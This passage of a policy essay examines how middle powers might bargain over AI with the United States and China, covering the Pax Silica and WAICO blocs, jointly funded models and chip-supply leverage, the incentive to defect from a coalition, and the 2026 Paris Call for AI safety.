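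Cuba fails all three conditions. It is one of WAICO's founders, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The United States has kept a trade embargo on Cuba since the early 1960s and does not want it in Pax Silica. Cuba therefore cannot threaten to move to the American side and has to take roughly what China offers. China could also replace Cuba easily, since 28 founders would remain if it left. Cuba has nickel and cobalt, but American companies may not buy them. WAICO could still be worth joining for Cuba, because free training and open models are useful to a poor country, even one without leverage.

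### Who writes the rules

Countries that joined Pax Silica after its launch signed a text that others had already agreed on. The copy that Lithuania's government published in September 2026 has the same sentences on trusted partners and the full stack as the December 2025 version, although the group had more than tripled in size. Even Japan, a founder and a major supplier of chip materials, described itself as supporting an American effort in its joint statement with the United States.

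The San Francisco Declaration gives members more room to negotiate. It proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. Ten governments could use them to negotiate details such as whose inspectors certify a shipment. India's presence shows that a country can join the core group without having been a founder. None of the working groups is specifically about testing dangerous models.

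WAICO's founders had a year between China's proposal and the signing to ask for changes. The official summary still reads like a Chinese draft, since it uses "extensive consultation", a phrase Beijing has long used for its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Kazakhstan says it wants a voice in setting AI standards, and Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should "remain only a consumer" of AI, but nobody has publicly traced a clause in either group's founding text to Kazakhstan.

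Kazakhstan, the only country in both groups, could still propose that Pax Silica's working group on technology security and WAICO use the same short form for reporting AI accidents, so that a company or ministry would have to learn only one. It would need one of the ten San Francisco signatories to put the idea to the Pax Silica working group.

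## Smaller countries acting together

The United States and China could each manage without Kazakhstan, which bargains with them on its own, but they would find it much harder to manage without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany together. In *'The Old Order is Not Coming Back'*, a speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that middle powers "aren't powerless" and can build a new international order. In AI, they could jointly buy technology, pay for a frontier model, withhold supplies that chipmakers need, or write a treaty and press the United States and China to accept it.

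### Shared purchasing and computing power

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their public purchasing in fields such as telecommunications and defence, and let one another's companies compete for the contracts. A company with a signed government contract can borrow against it and start building before it has private customers. Brookings puts purchasing by public authorities in the EU at about €2 trillion a year. That is 200 times the public money behind the EU's planned AI computing centres. The governments would mostly redirect money they already plan to spend, so the EU would not need a new round of joint borrowing.

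The plan concentrates on industrial AI, such as robots and control systems for hospitals, railways and power grids. American companies are less established there than in chatbots, and buyers may pay extra to keep Chinese controllers out of critical systems. Brookings expects the effort to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but says the most plausible European and national funds would provide only tens of billions. World Trade Organization rules also limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, although they make exceptions for security.

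Earlier European projects suggest that a joint scheme would need capital, a company responsible for the product and customers committed to buying it. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and customers who had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, an attempt to link European cloud providers, had a standards association but little capital and nobody responsible for a product, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes parts of the AI industry where a large shared market may matter more than national self-sufficiency.

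Governments could also negotiate jointly for access to American models. Leicht recommends long-term agreements in which a country offers data centres in return for guaranteed access. A country that buys access runs the risk that the developer will raise its prices, give scarce computing power to other customers, or cut the country off. Being able to switch between developers protects against high prices, and using data centres in several countries helps with shortages. Nothing protects fully against a cut-off, because AI can't be stockpiled the way oil can. European governments could, however, keep a developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback.

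Canada and the EU have gone furthest in sharing computing power. At a summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026, they launched an "Alliance for the Future" and Canada joined the EU's supercomputing programme. Canadian researchers and companies will get access to JUPITER, a German supercomputer (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*, 2026). The two sides also promised to work together on cloud services, data and models (Council of the EU, *Joint Statement*, 2026). *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026) connects the agreements with both partners' worsening relations with Washington.

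The JUPITER supercomputer has 24,000 graphics processors. If each works about as fast as an H100, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy the whole machine for four months. JUPITER is very useful for Canadian scientists, but a single gigawatt data centre holds about twenty times as many chips.

### A jointly funded frontier model

Several countries can share the cost of training a model, though each needs enough computing power to serve its own users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. After the joint training, each member could run the model at home as much as it liked. The article cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. It also describes French and British work on a method that would let national computing centres train a model together without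 sending their data abroad.

The article also argues that the talent exists, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for American labs, so the project would have to persuade them to come back.

Estimates of the cost differ enormously because they cover different things. The article says that a single training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and might cost several billion within a few years. Leicht puts a joint project at about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. That would fund an organisation that could catch up with the frontier and stay there, with about 3 million recent Nvidia chips. Those chips would fill about six one-gigawatt data centres, which would cost $264 billion to build at Epoch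 AI's prices. Leicht's total therefore looks reasonable if it also covers staff, electricity and replacement hardware.

The coalition Leicht has in mind is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. They could afford $125 billion a year, which is less than half a percent of their combined economic output. But Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would pay for a model with no clear customers, and thinks the project probably won't happen.

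The United States could also obstruct the project, which would need American licences for its chips. Its engineers would also want American coding agents, which do much of the programming at frontier labs. Washington issued its June order against foreign use of Anthropic's models less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos access to institutions in fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues note in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026).

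A half-funded project might be worse than none. Leicht warns that such projects fail slowly, and that a government that has spent a few hundred million dollars on one will keep waiting for results instead of negotiating access to better models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers should compete on how well their governments and economies adapt to frontier AI, and leave building it to others.

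Success would change the members' position in talks with the United States and China, because they would have powerful models of their own, and the two powers would need to hear about accidents involving those models. It would also add another competitor to the race, and Leicht notes that some safety advocates have been reluctant to support European computing projects for this reason. No group of governments has announced anything close to the money required.

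### Machines and materials that chipmakers cannot replace

The Netherlands could refuse export licences for ASML's lithography machines, and Japan could do the same for the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use with them. TSMC in Taiwan would be affected first. Its existing machines would keep working for a while, but its stocks of chemicals would run down much sooner. Nvidia would then receive fewer chips, and American developers would eventually have to slow their expansion. The chips already in their data centres would keep running, so an embargo would affect future models more than current ones.

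Winter-Levy argues that supply-chain bottlenecks are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models pull far ahead of cheap alternatives. The United States would then have the strongest reasons to restrict access, and a country that supplied something essential could discourage it from doing so. Leicht also tells middle powers to use their bottlenecks when they negotiate for access. Brookings disagrees and wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to protect these positions without using them as threats, because a threat would invite the confrontation they are trying to avoid.

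The dependence is mutual, since ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. The Dutch and Japanese governments have jointly restricted sales of chipmaking machines once, after reaching an understanding with the United States in January 2023, but they did so at the US government's request and the restrictions targeted China.

Using a bottleneck also encourages customers to develop alternatives. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School, cites Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. ASML's machines would be far harder to copy than a chemical, but an embargo would give the United States a reason to spend whatever it took to copy them.

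Retaliation can come before anyone finds a substitute. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order controlling the company in November. No group of countries has yet withheld chip machines or materials to obtain access to AI or to make a developer act more safely.

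### Why a member might take a private deal

Suppose five countries agree to withhold chip supplies until Washington guarantees them access to American models. The table gives invented yearly gains and losses for one of them, in billions of dollars.

| What this member does | The other four hold firm | The other four take private deals |
|---|---|---|
| Holds firm | +5 | −3 |
| Takes a private deal | +8 | +1 |

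If all five hold firm, each gains $5 billion. But Washington would pay well to break up the group, so a member that leaves for a private deal while the others stay gets $8 billion. A member that holds out alone gets only retaliation from Washington. The private deal is therefore better for each member whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, each gets $1 billion instead of $5 billion.

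A penalty for leaving can change this. If a departing member lost $4 billion of shared computing power and government contracts, its private deal would be worth only $4 billion after that loss, and it would stay as long as it expected the others to. The penalty would not stop a general panic, because a member that expected everyone else to leave would expect nobody to be left to impose it.

Brookings proposes that a country get access to shared computers, models and markets only while it keeps contributing to them. Members would make large decisions by supermajority, so no single government could block them. Members could still sign deals with American or Chinese companies if they did not hand over shared assets, which should mean they give up less by staying in the group.

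Side payments can help if Washington makes its generous offer to only one member. The other four could pay that member $1 billion each. It would have $9 billion, more than the private deal, and they would keep $4 billion each, rather than the $1 billion they would get if the group collapsed. But if all five had offers of $8 billion, the group would need $40 billion to match them and would have only $25 billion.

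Small groups are easier to hold together. If each member has a 95% chance of staying through the year, independently of the rest, a group of three has an 86% chance of remaining intact, while a group of 27 has a 25% chance. The EU had this problem when France at first opposed joining Pax Silica. A very small group may lack bargaining power, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together supply lithography machines, materials and much of the memory that AI chips need.

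The length of the private deal also matters, because Washington has less reason to reward a defector after the coalition has fallen apart. If the payment dropped from $8 billion to $1 billion after the first year, the defector would get $3 billion more in that year than if it had stayed, but $4 billion less in every later year. A patient government would stay, but one that needs American help against an invasion might not be able to wait. Brookings expects that Washington could use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part.

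### A treaty among countries without labs

Smaller countries could agree among themselves that nobody should train AI systems above a certain level of capability, and then ask the United States and China to accept the limit. The signatories would give up little, because none of them could build such a system soon. The plan's success would depend on what they did to persuade the two powers.

Conjecture, a London AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI have proposed that middle powers act together to restrain the development of the most advanced AI. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says their plan would have middle powers threaten critical digital infrastructure to put pressure on a former ally. Leicht praises the proposal's honesty about how much pressure would be necessary. But members would have no way to back out, and Washington would offer any of them a large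 reward for defecting. In the table's terms, holding firm alone would cost far more than $3 billion, and the reward would be far more than $8 billion.

Some campaigners want the United Nations to adopt red lines for AI first and work out enforcement later, so that governments have a text ready when the public demands action. Leicht suspects that most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI have never heard of the campaign. Still, a ready draft could be useful after a serious accident, when governments may act as quickly as they did after Chernobyl.

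Treaties on weapons offer a mixed precedent. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a ban on nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Canada had more success in 1997 with a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which most countries joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. American forces have hardly used such mines since the Gulf War of 1991, six years before the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. A ban among smaller countries can therefore change what its members do without binding the states that matter most, and members may leave when they feel threatened.

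### Leicht's case for leaving the frontier alone

Leicht thinks that safety advocates in smaller countries should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese developers build their models, writing that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." Leicht argues that rules aimed at foreign companies work best when few politicians are paying attention. Europe's data protection law spread partly because mid-level officials had negotiated it, and companies had begun to comply, before much opposition formed. Presidents now pay attention to AI, and a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the White House for help.

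Leicht also believes the attempt does harm. American opponents of regulation can dismiss safety rules as European or as a step towards world government. Advocates who openly discuss using foreign laws to constrain the United States make Washington more suspicious of treaties it might otherwise have tolerated. They also lose support at home, because they ask their government to use its limited influence in Washington for the whole world's benefit when it also needs that influence for trade and defence.

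The alternative is to prepare for AI that other countries build. Leicht wants governments to invest in defences against AI-assisted attacks, perhaps with some of the money Europe is already spending on rearmament. Governments also need a plan for workers who lose their jobs while the profits go to American companies they cannot easily tax. Leicht worries that countries which handle this badly could become desperate enough to start conflicts or cut off chip supplies, which would make the development of advanced AI more dangerous for everyone. Countries that become stronger may eventually regain some influence over that development.

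Events support part of Leicht's argument. The White House interrupted British testing of American models in September 2026 with a simple request. But OpenAI had earlier fixed weaknesses that British testers found, and nine companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit had set a deadline. No smaller country threatened anyone in either case. The argument is therefore stronger against coercion than against offering developers useful expertise or asking them for something they can easily give. The claim that outside pressure damages the safety cause rests mainly on Leicht's reading of American politics, and any such damage would be hard to separate from the effect of the change of president.

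### Disagreements over facts and values

Brookings and Liu's case for coalitions overlaps with Leicht's more than it first appears to. Neither Brookings nor Liu expects smaller countries to decide how OpenAI trains its next model. Brookings wants them to have enough alternatives that a foreign government cannot dictate to them. Liu recommends small, trusted groups whose members each supply something the others need. Liu's example is the supply chain for optical components in advanced AI chips, which links French, Israeli, Swedish and American companies. But those companies cooperate for commercial reasons, so the example does not show that their governments could bargain together.

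Brookings and Leicht disagree about how far cheap models will lag behind the best ones. Brookings observes that Chinese open-weight models are already close to the frontier and cost little to run. If that continues, a country can lose access to American models without much harm, and has little reason to risk a confrontation over it. Leicht expects the gap to widen, which would make guaranteed access to the best models much more valuable.

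Brookings and Leicht also differ on whether Washington would tolerate independent cooperation. Brookings points out that the State Department, in its draft letter to America's AI partners, objected to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China. That wording could cover a project between Europe and Japan that did not involve China. Brookings thinks such a coalition can survive American pressure if it diversifies its suppliers and binds its members. Leicht is more doubtful that governments with different politics would stay together, and no coalition has yet tested this.

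Other disagreements are about what a country should want. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) objects to the idea that Europe should offer almost anything in exchange for frontier models, including energy and permits for American data-centre companies. In an earlier reply to Leicht, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), Caffarra warned that combining Europe's industrial knowledge with American models would deepen its dependence. Caffarra and Leicht might disagree on how much control Europe should give up for growth, even if they agreed on how much growth the American models would bring.

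The sharpest conflict is between national and global aims. Leicht says that using chip bottlenecks to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal". But suppose a Dutch minister sees a 10% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone, and a 2% chance that an embargo would prevent it. The embargo would then save about 36,000 of 18 million Dutch lives on average, and the minister might accept a deep recession for that. A colleague who puts the risk from AI at 0.01% would expect the embargo to save 36 lives and would reject it. Much of this dispute is factual, about how dangerous AI is and whether the embargo would work. But they might also disagree about whether a Dutch government should count lives saved abroad.

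### Since Davos

In the ten months after Carney's speech, Canada took part in the two clearest attempts to turn it into AI policy, including an agreement with the EU on shared computing. A group of Canadian foreign-policy experts had already called for a wider "Middle Power Charter", and *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) urged governments to put technology at its centre. *Canada's AI Playbook*, by David Lametti, Canada's representative at the United Nations, describes a policy of building national capacity and joining a different coalition for each issue.

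The other attempt was the Paris Call for AI Safety, which the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) says they will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also committed to independent evaluation and to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, which left companies to judge themselves, though an American company could still argue that the relevant authority is the US government.

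Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the first list of companies did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The Paris Call is the closest thing to a joint demand for limits from countries without frontier labs, but it is a voluntary agreement with some developers, not a treaty aimed at the two powers.

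In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), published in The Straits Times after Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the columnist Gideon Rachman thinks that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. That dependence explains the low payoff for holding firm in the payoff table. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects instead that private companies now write the rules of AI. This is partly a reason to deal with companies directly, as the six governments did in Paris.

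Canada would not have gained access to JUPITER without the agreement, but that access has no obvious effect on what American or Chinese developers do. The Paris Call might affect them, though a few weeks is too short a time to tell. Its signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, apart from sensitive details, so outsiders can check whether OpenAI and Anthropic start to publish results they previously kept private.
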